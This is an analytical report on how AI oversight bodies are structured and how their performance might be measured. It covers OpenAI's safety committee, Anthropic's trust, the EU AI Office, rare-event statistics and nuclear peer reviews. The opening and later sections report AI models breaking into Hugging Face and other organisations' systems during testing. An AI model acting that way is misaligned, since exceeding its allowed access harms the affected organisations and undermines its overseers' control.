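# Formal structure and actual performance of AI regulators and AI company governance boards

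## What are the formal structure and the performance of an oversight body?

An oversight body is a regulator, government institute, board, board committee or trust whose job is to check a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). One such body, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, has written authority to halt the release of a model, under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). This authority does not ensure that the committee would learn of a problem in time to use it. In July 2026 OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public record of whether the company had told the committee about earlier failures to contain its models.

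An oversight body's formal structure is what its founding documents say about its mandate, members, powers, funding and independence. Its performance is what it does and how that affects risk. The committee's authority is part of its formal structure, while finding out and acting in time are part of its performance. Legislators and company lawyers mostly work on formal structure because they can redraft it. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, make the same observation about regulators of telecoms, energy and finance, and see little reason to think that independence on paper automatically produces independence in practice.

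### The bodies that oversee AI

Some overseers sit inside the companies. A board of directors governs a company and can dismiss its chief executive, and it often assigns one subject, such as audit or safety, to a committee of a few directors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each have a board inside a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' returns. Anthropic's stated benefit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic has written that this corporate form permits directors to balance public interests against profit but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders.

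Both companies have another layer above the board. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the commercial company's directors. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trustees can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the founders control the vote on the other three. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and have to work through the directors they elect. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names two of its members.

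Regulators oversee AI companies from outside. Hanretty and Koop's *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* defines regulation as making and enforcing an authoritative set of rules for the private sector, which includes writing the rules, scrutinising conduct and punishing breaches. The European Commission's AI Office does much of this for general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In the United States, state attorneys general do some of this work. California's enforces SB 53, a state law that basically requires a developer to adopt a safety plan of its own choice and not to violate it or lie about it, according to a watchdog founder who spoke to Fortune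 (2026). Delaware's attorney general reviews OpenAI every quarter together with California's, and told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to.

A government evaluation institute tests models and reports on them, but it normally cannot fine a developer or forbid a release. Its access to models depends on agreements with developers. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI reached such agreements with the US and UK institutes in 2024. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) described a formal commitment to national-security evaluations with the US institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

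| Kind of body | What it is | Where AI has one | Main power on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | The people who govern a company | OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's commercial company, Anthropic | Dismiss the chief executive |
| Board committee | A few directors with one subject to watch | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee; Anthropic's safety and risk committee | At OpenAI, halt a release |
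| Trust | Trustees who hold special shares and no financial stake | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove most directors |
| Public benefit corporation | A legal form, not a body | OpenAI's commercial company, Anthropic | None of its own; it changes what directors must weigh |
| Regulator | A public authority that enforces rules | EU AI Office, EU national authorities, California's attorney general | Demand information, seek or impose penalties |
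| Government evaluation institute | A public body that tests models | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, UK AI Security Institute | None over release; access by agreement |

The academic literature is mostly about agencies that are independent of elected politicians, and the regulators in the table don't fit that description well. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware are themselves elected politicians. Findings about independent agencies may still apply to these regulators, but that can't be assumed.

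### The parts of formal structure

The California memorandum is a good specimen because it covers nearly everything that a designer of an oversight body has to settle.

- The mandate is the task. The committee's is to oversee and review OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. On such matters the directors of the commercial company may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' returns.
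- Composition is who sits on the body and what else they do. The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and not of the commercial company, and within a year at least one more director had to serve on the nonprofit board alone.
- Appointment and removal decide whom the members have reason to please. The nonprofit's board has the sole power to appoint the commercial company's directors, and can remove them.
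- Money and staff: the commercial company must supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two cannot agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- Information rights entitle a body to see documents, models, incidents and staff without relying on the goodwill of those it checks. The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees, and receives whatever that board regularly receives, plus anything further it gets about safety.
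- The power to stop or punish is, here, the authority to require safety measures up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

This text is fairly strong but leaves gaps. The chair's information right covers only what reaches the commercial board, so if engineers never report an incident to that board, the chair does not hear of it by this route either. The explicit stopping power covers releases, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. The committee also has an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security, which might extend to testing, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets those words.

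Formal independence is protection from outside control that is written into the law or charter. Gilardi built a widely used index of it for regulators, which covers items such as the length of the head's term, whether the term is renewable, who appoints and can dismiss the head, where the budget comes from, and who can overturn decisions. Datla and Revesz, in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, looked for similar features in American agencies: protection from removal, several members instead of one head, partisan balance, and authority over the budget.

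Hanretty and Koop object that such indices often mix up independence with breadth of powers. An agency may have few powers and exercise them freely, or many powers and exercise them on a minister's orders, so a score that adds the two together can't show which one made a difference. Hanretty and Koop surveyed 175 agencies and fitted a statistical model of the kind examiners use to see which test questions measure the same ability. How an agency's executives are appointed and whether it alone has authority in its field, two common items in the indices, were unrelated to the rest. The distinction matters for AI because the AI Office has broad powers but sits inside a political institution, while the members of Anthropic's trust are financially disinterested but have only one narrow power. A single score for "strong governance" would hide that difference. It also matters whom a body is independent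 from. For a regulator, the relevant groups are politicians and the industry; for a company board, they are the managers and the investors.

### What counts as performance

Performance has three parts, each harder to observe than the last. The first is acts, or outputs, such as an inspection, a delay, a fine or a demand for documents. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 29 August 2026. These are formal demands that normally open an investigation.

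A company's decision to delay a model is not necessarily an act of the body that oversees it, so a count of the body's acts has to distinguish between the two. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the decision was explained by OpenAI's head of safety systems, who was not a member of the company's oversight committee.

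Performance also includes the quality of decisions, meaning whether the body acted on good information, soon enough, and for reasons within its mandate. If a committee imposed two delays, it could have been overseeing carefully, or it could have missed ten other occasions that called for a delay. Outsiders cannot tell which without dates and reasons. Gilardi and Maggetti add that regulators tend to have broad and unclear goals, and that consumers, firms and officials disagree about what a good decision would be.

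The outcome matters most, meaning the change in risk compared with what would have happened without the body. A request for information lowers risk only if somebody at the developer behaves differently because of it, or because they expected it. A body with no visible acts may therefore be reducing risk, because developers are careful when they know it exists, or it may be doing nothing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). That seems the right standard for overseers as well, though results are hard to read when the harm is rare.

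### From written rules to outcomes

Formal design can reduce risk only by way of several steps. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, set out the chain for regulators: provisions in a statute have to lead to independent behaviour, the behaviour to policy decisions, and the decisions to better outcomes. For AI it makes sense to add capacity, because a body can be free of outside control and still lack the staff or knowledge to do anything with its freedom:

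written rules → actual independence and capacity → decisions → outcomes

Actual independence, the degree to which a body makes decisions free of outside control in practice, can be greater or less than the law provides. Hanretty and Koop give the example of Commonwealth countries, where statutes give ministers wide powers over agencies but ministers aren't meant to use them regularly, so the agencies are more independent than the statutes suggest. Elsewhere, politicians habitually ignore provisions that get in their way. Actual independence also depends on an agency's age and reputation, and on the number of veto players, the actors whose consent politicians need to reward or punish a regulator. A regulator that is independent of politicians may still suffer capture, meaning that it serves the firms it is supposed to check, so Gilardi and Maggetti look at contacts and job moves between the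 regulator and both politicians and firms. Company boards face a similar problem. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and the legal scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

A lack of capacity is a less visible kind of failure. Days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's nonprofit has a contractual right to staff and resources, yet *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that anyone supports the committee full-time, and the committee's members are all part-time.

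An independent and well-staffed body can still decide badly or fail to decide, probably most often because it lacks information. The AI Office has tried to gather information in ways other than formal requests. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a panel of 60 independent experts, a complaints tool and a whistleblower tool. Even so, the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, as civil-society groups complained in an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Another reason is that someone else makes the routine decisions. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to choose to intervene. Intervening takes some courage, as does fining a large foreign company. After the Commission announced a fine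 on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Finally, a sound decision may not change the outcome. The developer may comply in form only, or the order may come after the damage. The order may also apply to the wrong stage of development. For example, a ban on release would not stop a model from doing harm during testing. The harm may also come from a different company. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI's committee has no authority over either company.

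Good rules can be only weakly connected to good outcomes even when each step between them usually succeeds, because the probabilities of success multiply. If, for illustration, each of the three steps succeeds 80% of the time once the previous step has succeeded, good rules lead to a good outcome about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

### Necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful

People often confuse three claims about formal design when they argue about oversight. The first is that good design is necessary, meaning that no body performs well without it, so the probability of good performance given weak design is zero. The second is that good design is sufficient, meaning that every well-designed body performs well, so the probability of good performance given strong design is one. The third, more modest claim is that good performance is more likely with strong design than with weak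 design.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days. This is evidence that formal powers are not enough to make oversight effective. It provides very little evidence about whether they help, although people sometimes cite it as proof that they are worthless.

Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. In a comparison of 16 European regulators, the German financial regulator and the Swedish competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong formal protection but little independence in practice. Even actual independence and a large staff together are not sufficient for good performance. Britain's Financial Services Authority, another of their examples, was independent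 in law and in practice, had important powers and employed more than 2,500 people, but it failed to prevent the financial crisis that began in 2008.

An oversight body needs formal powers to take certain actions. For example, the duties of general-purpose model developers under the EU's AI Act began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026, however determined its officials were. Lowering risk does not always require a law, however, since a developer can hold back a dangerous model without being ordered to.

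The modest claim has better support, at least for the first step. Hanretty and Koop studied seven sectors in 17 Western European countries and found formal independence to be "an important determinant" of actual independence, alongside the rule of law and the number of veto players. They could not observe actual independence directly, so they estimated it from the turnover of agency heads, including how often a head was replaced within six months of a change of government. Gilardi and Maggetti also found a positive relationship among 16 regulators, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. This is compatible with Hanretty and Koop's finding, because 16 cases are too few to rule out a moderate tendency.

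Neither comparison covers outcomes, and in 2010 Gilardi and Maggetti called the effect of independence on performance "a largely unanswered question". One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity or sufficiency, but anecdotes cannot refute the modest claim, so testing it requires comparing many bodies, strong and weak, in otherwise similar conditions. AI has only a handful of bodies, most of them set up since 2023, so for now the larger samples have to come from older industries.

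## How can performance be measured when the harm is rare?

Comparing strong and weak oversight bodies requires a measure of how well each one performs. Oversight is meant to prevent harm, but counting the worst harms can mislead because they are rare, and a company can go years without one even if nobody competent is watching it. Evaluators therefore also count more frequent events, such as inspections and near misses, though these counts can mislead too.

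### Four kinds of measure

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, sorts indicators of a regulator's performance into input, process, output and outcome. *Listening • Learning • Leading*, a framework for Alberta's energy regulator by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2015), adds companies' behaviour as the link between a regulator's actions and the outcomes. For AI, a useful addition is the warning signs that appear before a disaster. This gives four kinds of measure: the regulator's actions, companies' behaviour, warning signs and outcomes.

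- Inputs are what a body has to work with, mainly staff, budget and expertise. They capture capacity and are easy to compare. A very low figure can rule out good performance on work that takes many people, but a high one proves little, as the case of Britain's Financial Services Authority showed.
- Outputs, such as inspections, delays and fines, show that a body uses its powers. The trouble is that the number of fines rises when overseers work harder and also when companies behave worse.
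- Intermediate signs include near misses (failures that could have done serious harm but happened not to), the time it takes to detect a failure, and repeat violations. They are more common than disasters and closer to the harm than a budget is. They mislead if small failures have different causes from large ones, or if people stop reporting them.
- Outcomes are what the public cares about, but the amount of harm also depends on the developer, on attackers and on luck. Coglianese points out that a regulator could score highly on transparency and staff training and still see a disaster in its industry, because it shares control of the risk with the companies.

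The choice of measure depends on who will use the result. Coglianese gives the example of Dan Esty, who ran Connecticut's environment department. Esty tracked how long permit applications had been waiting for use inside the department, while for outsiders the department collected measures such as nitrogen levels in Long Island Sound.

Many regulators tend to measure the quality of their own processes, and they can do well on that measure without knowing whether anyone is safer. A paper from the Mercatus Center, an American think tank, cites statistical evidence that regulatory agencies are less likely to judge themselves by outcomes. A 2018 OECD survey of energy, communications, transport and water regulators found that 78% collected information on the quality of their own regulatory process and 57% published it.

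### The arithmetic of rare events

Surgeons have faced the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) responds to surgeons who claimed zero deaths or complications in their series of operations. Such a record does not mean the risk is zero, and the article recommends a rule from the statistician Hanley for calculating how high it could be. If none of n patients had a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided that n is more than 30.

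A similar rule holds for incidents over time. Suppose that serious incidents strike a company at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The probability of no incident in n years is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05
λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3
λ ≈ 3/n

The formula for a rate over time is exact apart from rounding, so the condition about 30 patients doesn't apply here. Thirty years without a serious incident would put the upper bound at 0.1 incidents a year. Two such years put it at 1.5, so a committee with that record could still be overseeing a company that will average three serious incidents every two years.

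OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is about two years old. If the Hugging Face break-in counts as one serious incident in that time, the exact 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.013 to 2.8, or from one incident in 80 years to nearly three a year.

Comparing two groups of bodies takes far more data. Suppose companies under weak oversight each average 0.2 serious incidents a year, or one every five years, and strong oversight halves this to 0.1. Researchers normally want a test with at most a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding a real one (the test's power). The calculation is short because the square root of a random count of this kind has a variance of about 1/4, whatever the count's average.

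1. Over T years the expected counts are 0.2T and 0.1T. Their square roots differ by (√0.2 − √0.1)√T = (0.447 − 0.316)√T ≈ 0.131√T.
2. The difference between two such square roots has a variance of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so its standard deviation is about 0.707.
3. The 5% test requires 1.96 standard deviations and the 80% power another 0.84, which makes 2.80. So 0.131√T must equal 2.80 × 0.707 ≈ 1.98.
4. This gives √T ≈ 15.1 and T ≈ 229.

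Each group therefore needs about 230 years of observation, with 46 incidents expected under weak oversight and 23 under strong. Observing 23 companies in each group for ten years would be enough if their incidents were independent and their underlying rates similar. But there aren't 46 developers of the most capable models, and the models change so quickly that an incident rate from ten years ago would be of little use in estimating the present one. Even if strong oversight cut the rate tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02 incidents a year, each group would need roughly 40 years of observation.

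A short record with no incidents is only weak evidence that the true rate is low. The chance of two years without an incident is 82% if the true rate is 0.1 a year and 67% if it is 0.2. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should move only to about 55% for the lower one after two such years.

Ranking bodies by the upper bound, as if it were an estimate, would be a mistake because a new body would nearly always look more dangerous than an old one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later calculations to be conservative can backfire, and recommends starting from everything already known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of these bounds compounds the pessimism. There is little prior knowledge about AI risk, but a wide range that reflects this uncertainty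 is better than a worst case that people later mistake for a forecast.

The same formula also shows why near misses are so attractive. The observation time falls in proportion to how common the events are:

| Rate under weak oversight | Rate under strong oversight | Years needed for each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year | 0.1 a year | about 230 |
| 2 a year | 1 a year | about 23 |
| 20 a year | 10 a year | about 2.3 |

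If near misses are a hundred times as common as disasters, a comparison based on near misses takes a little over two years instead of centuries. This works only if whatever halves the near misses also reduces the disasters. A company could eliminate hundreds of small permission errors by its models without fixing the one weakness that leads to a catastrophe.

### Luck, disclosure and targets

Even if there were many incidents to count, an evaluator would not know what the overseer had contributed. Each of the two delays that OpenAI's committee requested may have prevented an accident, held up a harmless model, or addressed a problem the engineers were about to fix anyway. To tell which, the evaluator would need to know what would have happened without the delay, which researchers call the counterfactual. *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and the Administrative State*, an article in a Cambridge journal,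 argues that the counterfactual is impossible to observe because regulatory decisions are singular, meaning that a state adopts one policy and nobody sees the results of those it rejected.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular decision, but evaluators can sometimes estimate it. Coglianese (2012), in *Improving Regulatory Performance through Ex Post Evaluation*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, ranks the methods. Randomised experiments are best, followed by statistical studies that try to isolate a rule's effect, and then by case studies matched as closely as possible. An AI regulator could choose at random which developers' incident logs to audit each quarter, although with so few developers it would learn slowly. A company committee could hardly run a similar experiment, because it would have to delay models at random.

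A committee can prepare for evaluation in advance. *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation* (Kay and Migueis, 2025), a paper published by the US Federal Reserve, recommends designing financial rules so that their effects can be measured later. The committee could do the same by writing down, on the day it asks for a delay, which flaw it suspects and what would prove it wrong. The developer could then keep the original version of the model and test it for that flaw. If the flaw is real and nobody else had reported it, the committee probably made a difference. If the tests find nothing, the delay may still have been a reasonable precaution, but it shouldn't count as an accident prevented.

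Incident counts also depend on how hard people look. Suppose, for illustration, that one developer has 10 serious failures in a year and its overseer finds 90% of them, while another has 20 and its overseer finds 30%. The published totals are 9 and 6, so the worse developer and the worse overseer both look better. Different reporting rules also make counts hard to compare. Alberta's energy regulator commissioned a review of pipeline safety in 2012, and Coglianese reports that the reviewers gave up on comparing leak statistics with other jurisdictions because each had its own rules on what companies must report. Recording who found each incident first partly corrects for these problems. A body that hears of most failures from the developer or from its own checks is performing better than one that learns of them from victims or journalists, even if its total is higher.

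A measure can also stop working once people know they will be judged by it. If a committee's reputation depended on the number of models it delayed, it would have a reason to delay harmless ones. A regulator that had to show a falling number of incidents could narrow the definition of an incident. Coglianese quotes the criminologist John Braithwaite's worry that performance indicators "risk the more measurable driving out the more important". He also quotes the public-management scholar Donald Moynihan, who advises managers not to attach strong incentives to goals they can measure only imperfectly. Nearly every goal of AI oversight fits that description, so it seems safer to use several measures and to treat a surprising number as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for an automatic reward or penalty.

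### How other fields assess overseers directly

Because harm is such a noisy signal, some established fields have outsiders examine the overseer itself. Coglianese contributed to one such effort at the OECD. *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (The Regulatory Review, 2014) says the resulting report offered governments a framework for finding out whether particular procedures had led to particular improvements, such as lower compliance costs or larger benefits. Coglianese's own essay recommends measuring the ultimate problem where possible. His preferred indicator is net benefit, the monetary value of all a rule's good effects minus that of all its bad ones. If the benefits can't be given a monetary value, evaluators can use the cost per unit of improvement or, as a last resort, the change in the problem alone. AI overseers will mostly have to use the change alone, since there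 is no agreed monetary value for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

The OECD also reviews individual regulators under its Performance Assessment Framework for Economic Regulators. Reviewers ask whether a regulator's money and staff match its objectives, and whether its internal processes support its work. On outcomes, the OECD says they look for a systematic assessment of the regulated companies and of the regulator's own impact, and ask whether the regulator uses the results properly. A good review therefore shows that a regulator can learn from its results, but not that those results are good. The OECD has applied the method to regulators as different as Colombia's communications regulator and Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency. Irish River Project's *OECD Report* (2022) summarises the Irish review, which covered the agency's role, resources, decision-making and systems for assessing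 its own performance.

Nuclear safety is the closest parallel to AI, because the feared accident is rare and very large. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run peer reviews of national nuclear regulators since 2006. Under the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), experts compare a country's regulatory approach with the agency's safety standards. The government has to ask for the review and remains responsible for safety.

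The IAEA's first full review of Britain, in October 2019, took 11 days, covered fifteen regulatory bodies and produced 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK*. A second team of seven senior regulators from seven countries, three IAEA staff and a Canadian observer later checked on progress. World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* reports that Britain had dealt with 19 of the recommendations and 10 of the suggestions. The team also made six new findings. It noted that some of the regulators could not recruit and keep enough specialists and inspectors, that this was affecting their work, and that pay reform might be necessary. An IAEA team carried out a similar follow-up in Belgium in March 2026, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Mission Recognizes Belgium’s Continued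 Commitment to Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2026).

The reviewers found a staffing problem that Britain's statutes would not have revealed, and they found it without waiting for an accident. The return visit is perhaps the most useful part, because it shows whether a regulator has followed the advice it accepted. But the figure of 19 out of 24 measures only how far Britain did what the reviewers asked, not whether they asked for the right things or how much safer the country became. Coglianese cites studies in which firms with better corporate governance ratings did not necessarily have better financial results, and ratings of AI companies' safety practices could have the same weakness. Peer reviewers may also go easy on colleagues who will one day review them. An AI version would need agreed standards for overseers, and experienced people from other countries to apply them.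 Both are scarce while most of the oversight bodies are only a few years old.

Investigators can also learn a lot from a single accident by examining how the overseers behaved beforehand, even though one accident is useless for estimating a rate. After an earthquake damaged the Dutch town of Huizinge in 2012, the Dutch Safety Board concluded that gas extraction had caused it. The board also examined how officials and the industry had made decisions for decades, including how they had treated people who were worried about earthquakes. Coglianese quotes its description of "a closed, consensus-driven system" with little room for opposing views.

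### Five tests for an AI oversight body

The same approach works for AI. Each of these tests can be applied to a regulator, a board committee or a trust after a single serious failure or near miss, without a long statistical record. If no outsider can find the answer, it should be recorded as "unknown", which is a finding about transparency and should not count as a pass or a fail.

1. Was it told? The evidence is a comparison between the developer's own log of serious failures and the reports that reached the body. It matters whether the news came from the developer or from the press.
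2. How soon? There are two delays to measure: from the failure to the developer's discovery of it, and from that discovery to the report. In the Hugging Face case the first was about a week. A body can have excellent information rights and still be useless if the first delay is long.
3. Did it act? A dated decision with reasons is the best evidence. A reasoned decision to leave the developer alone counts as acting, while silence does not.
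4. Was it obeyed? The developer should have changed something concrete, for example by moving a release date or stopping a training run, and someone outside the developer should have confirmed it.
5. Did the problem recur? A second failure of the same kind is a worse sign than the first, even if it does no damage, because by then both the developer and the overseer had been warned.

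## Does legal independence make regulators independent and effective in other fields?

Western Europe has enough regulators of telecoms, energy, finance, food and medicines to compare statistically. Researchers have found a modest link between strong legal protection and independence in practice, although the study with the most agencies suggests the opposite. There is much less evidence that independence then improves results.

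### How to score independence on paper

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, compared 106 regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors, using questionnaires in which officials reported what their statutes provided. The resulting index runs from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence) and gives equal weight to five dimensions: the status of the agency's head, the status of its management board, its relationship with government and parliament, its control over its money and organisation, and its competencies, meaning whether it alone decides matters in its field.

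The five dimensions contain 21 questions, and each possible answer has a score between 0 and 1. A term of more than eight years for the head scores 1, for example, while a five-year term scores 0.60 and no fixed term scores 0. The answers within a dimension are averaged, and so are the five dimensions. Here is the calculation for an invented agency with fairly ordinary rules:

| Dimension | What the invented statute provides | Scores | Average |
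|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Five-year term; the government collectively makes the appointment; dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy; no other government post; one renewal; no requirement to be independent | 0.60, 0.25, 0.67, 1, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| Board | Four-year terms; one minister makes the appointments; no rule on dismissal; no rule on other government posts; more than one renewal; members must be independent | 0.40, 0, 0.33, 0, 0, 1 | 0.29 |
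| Government and parliament | The statute declares the agency independent; it sends annual reports to the government and to parliament for information only; a specialised body can overturn its decisions | 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Money and organisation | Money comes from the government and from industry fees; an audit office controls the budget; the agency decides its own structure; it shares staffing decisions with the government | 0.50, 0.67, 1, 0.50 | 0.67 |
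| Competencies | The agency shares its powers with the government | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The invented agency scores 0.49, the average of the last column. Gilardi's 106 regulators averaged 0.41, and the highest scored 0.83. But 23 of them scored 0 because a ministry, rather than a separate agency, regulated the sector. Without those 23, the average is about 0.52, slightly above the invented agency's score.

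Utility regulators were on average about twice as independent on paper as regulators of food, medicines and the environment. Gilardi argues that governments give up control where they need people to believe their promises. In the standard example, from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, a government announces that it will not build flood defences for houses on a flood plain. People expect it to relent, so they build there anyway, and it does relent. Investors in a telephone network similarly worry that a later government will change the rules, because they cannot take the network away if it does. An independent regulator makes the original promise more believable. A government that expects to lose the next election also has a reason to create one, to protect its policies from its successor.

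Neither motive has much to do with preventing accidents. Because of these motives, governments do not grant legal independence at random, so agencies with strong protection differ from the others in other ways besides their statutes.

### What is wrong with the index

One of Hanretty and Koop's five objections to indices of this kind is that they count breadth of powers as independence. If the invented agency no longer had to share its powers with the government, its competencies score would rise from 0.25 to 1 and its total from 0.49 to 0.64. Extending its head's term from five years to more than eight would add only 0.013 to the total. The change in powers counts eleven times as much as the change in job security only because the competencies dimension has a single question.

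Another objection is that a statute with no rule on whether board members may hold government office gets the same score as one that expressly allows it, although the drafters may have thought a ban too obvious to write down. The ranking of answers is also doubtful. Appointment by parliament scores higher than appointment by the cabinet, but a cabinet often has a majority in parliament, and letting each party pick its own board members can produce a very partisan board. The weights are arbitrary. Finally, the index spaces the answers equally. Going from one permitted reappointment to several lowers the score as much as going from none to one, even though someone who has served two terms may not want a third.

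Hanretty and Koop's alternative is to let the data set the weights. They approached 502 regulatory bodies around the world, and 175 answered Gilardi's questions. To check the answers, Hanretty and Koop read the statutes of 20 European competition authorities themselves, and the two sets of data agreed fairly well. Their model assumes that each agency has some unobserved amount of formal independence, θ, and that its tendency to have a strong provision on a given item is:

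tendency = α + βθ + random error

Here α reflects how common strong provisions on that item are, and β shows how closely the item follows formal independence in general. An item with a β near zero doesn't help predict the rest of the statute. Hanretty and Koop dropped the four items whose β was near zero or negative: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, whether the agency has exclusive competence, and what it must report to parliament. The most informative item was the length of board members' terms.

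The model is an improvement, but it identifies provisions that tend to appear together in statutes, which aren't necessarily the ones that prevent political interference. An unusual clause could work very well and still get almost no weight. Hanretty and Koop accept that the method of appointment may matter for independence in practice, even though it is a poor guide to the rest of the law.

### From law to practice

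Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared 16 Western European regulators and concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. He used fuzzy-set analysis, a method suited to small samples, in which the researcher scores each agency from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to sets such as "formally independent agencies" and "agencies that are independent in practice". An agency that scores higher in practice than on paper shows that formal independence isn't necessary, and one that scores lower shows that it isn't sufficient. A chart by Gilardi and Maggetti shows agencies of both kinds.

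For independence from politicians, the scores for independence in practice include how often people move between politics and the agency, how often the two sides are in contact, how partisan the nominations are, and how much politicians influence the budget. When Gilardi and Maggetti fitted a straight line to the 16 agencies, an extra point of formal independence was associated with 0.37 extra points of actual independence, with a standard error of 0.43. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.3, so the data are consistent with formal independence translating fully into actual independence, having no effect on it, or reducing it.

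Maggetti's comparison also suggests that factors outside the statute affect independence. Older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians, as did agencies with strong formal protection in political systems with several veto players. The agencies most independent of industry were those active in European networks of regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti attribute this to the expertise agencies get from their foreign counterparts and the potential allies they gain.

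Hanretty and Koop wanted a measure that they could collect for many more agencies, so they traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 countries. Their measure has two parts:

- Vulnerability is the share of changes of government after which the agency also changed its chief executive within six months.
- Turnover is one divided by the average number of years that a chief executive stays.

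An agency that lost its head soon after one of four changes of government has a vulnerability of 0.25. If its heads serve five years on average, its turnover is 0.20. Hanretty and Koop put the two figures on a common scale, averaged them and reversed the result, so that a higher score means more independence.

In a typical case of low independence, the Portuguese government decided not to reappoint Abel Mateus as head of the competition authority after he had quarrelled with ministers over antitrust measures against former state-owned utilities. But heads also leave for better jobs, and a head who always does what ministers want may stay for decades, which makes the agency look independent. Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 executives who had served 12 years or more and found little sign of such obedience. One of them, Valfrid Paulsson of Sweden's environmental agency, had successfully opposed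 a government plan to dam a river.

After adjustment for the rule of law and the number of veto players, a rise of one standard deviation in formal independence was associated with a modest rise in actual independence, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A rise of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had by far the largest effect. For the Greek financial regulator to overtake the German one in actual independence, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give its regulator the third-highest formal independence in the sample.

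This finding is fairly fragile. The unadjusted correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. When Hanretty and Koop counted replacements within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level.

*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2015) covers 684 appointments to top jobs at 92 agencies in 16 countries between 1996 and 2013. Ennser-Jedenastik searched annual reports, biographical databases and press archives for appointees' ties to a governing party, such as party membership, a candidacy or a job as a politician's aide. Of the fifth of appointees whose agencies had the least legal independence, 14% had such ties, compared with 35% of the fifth whose agencies had the most.

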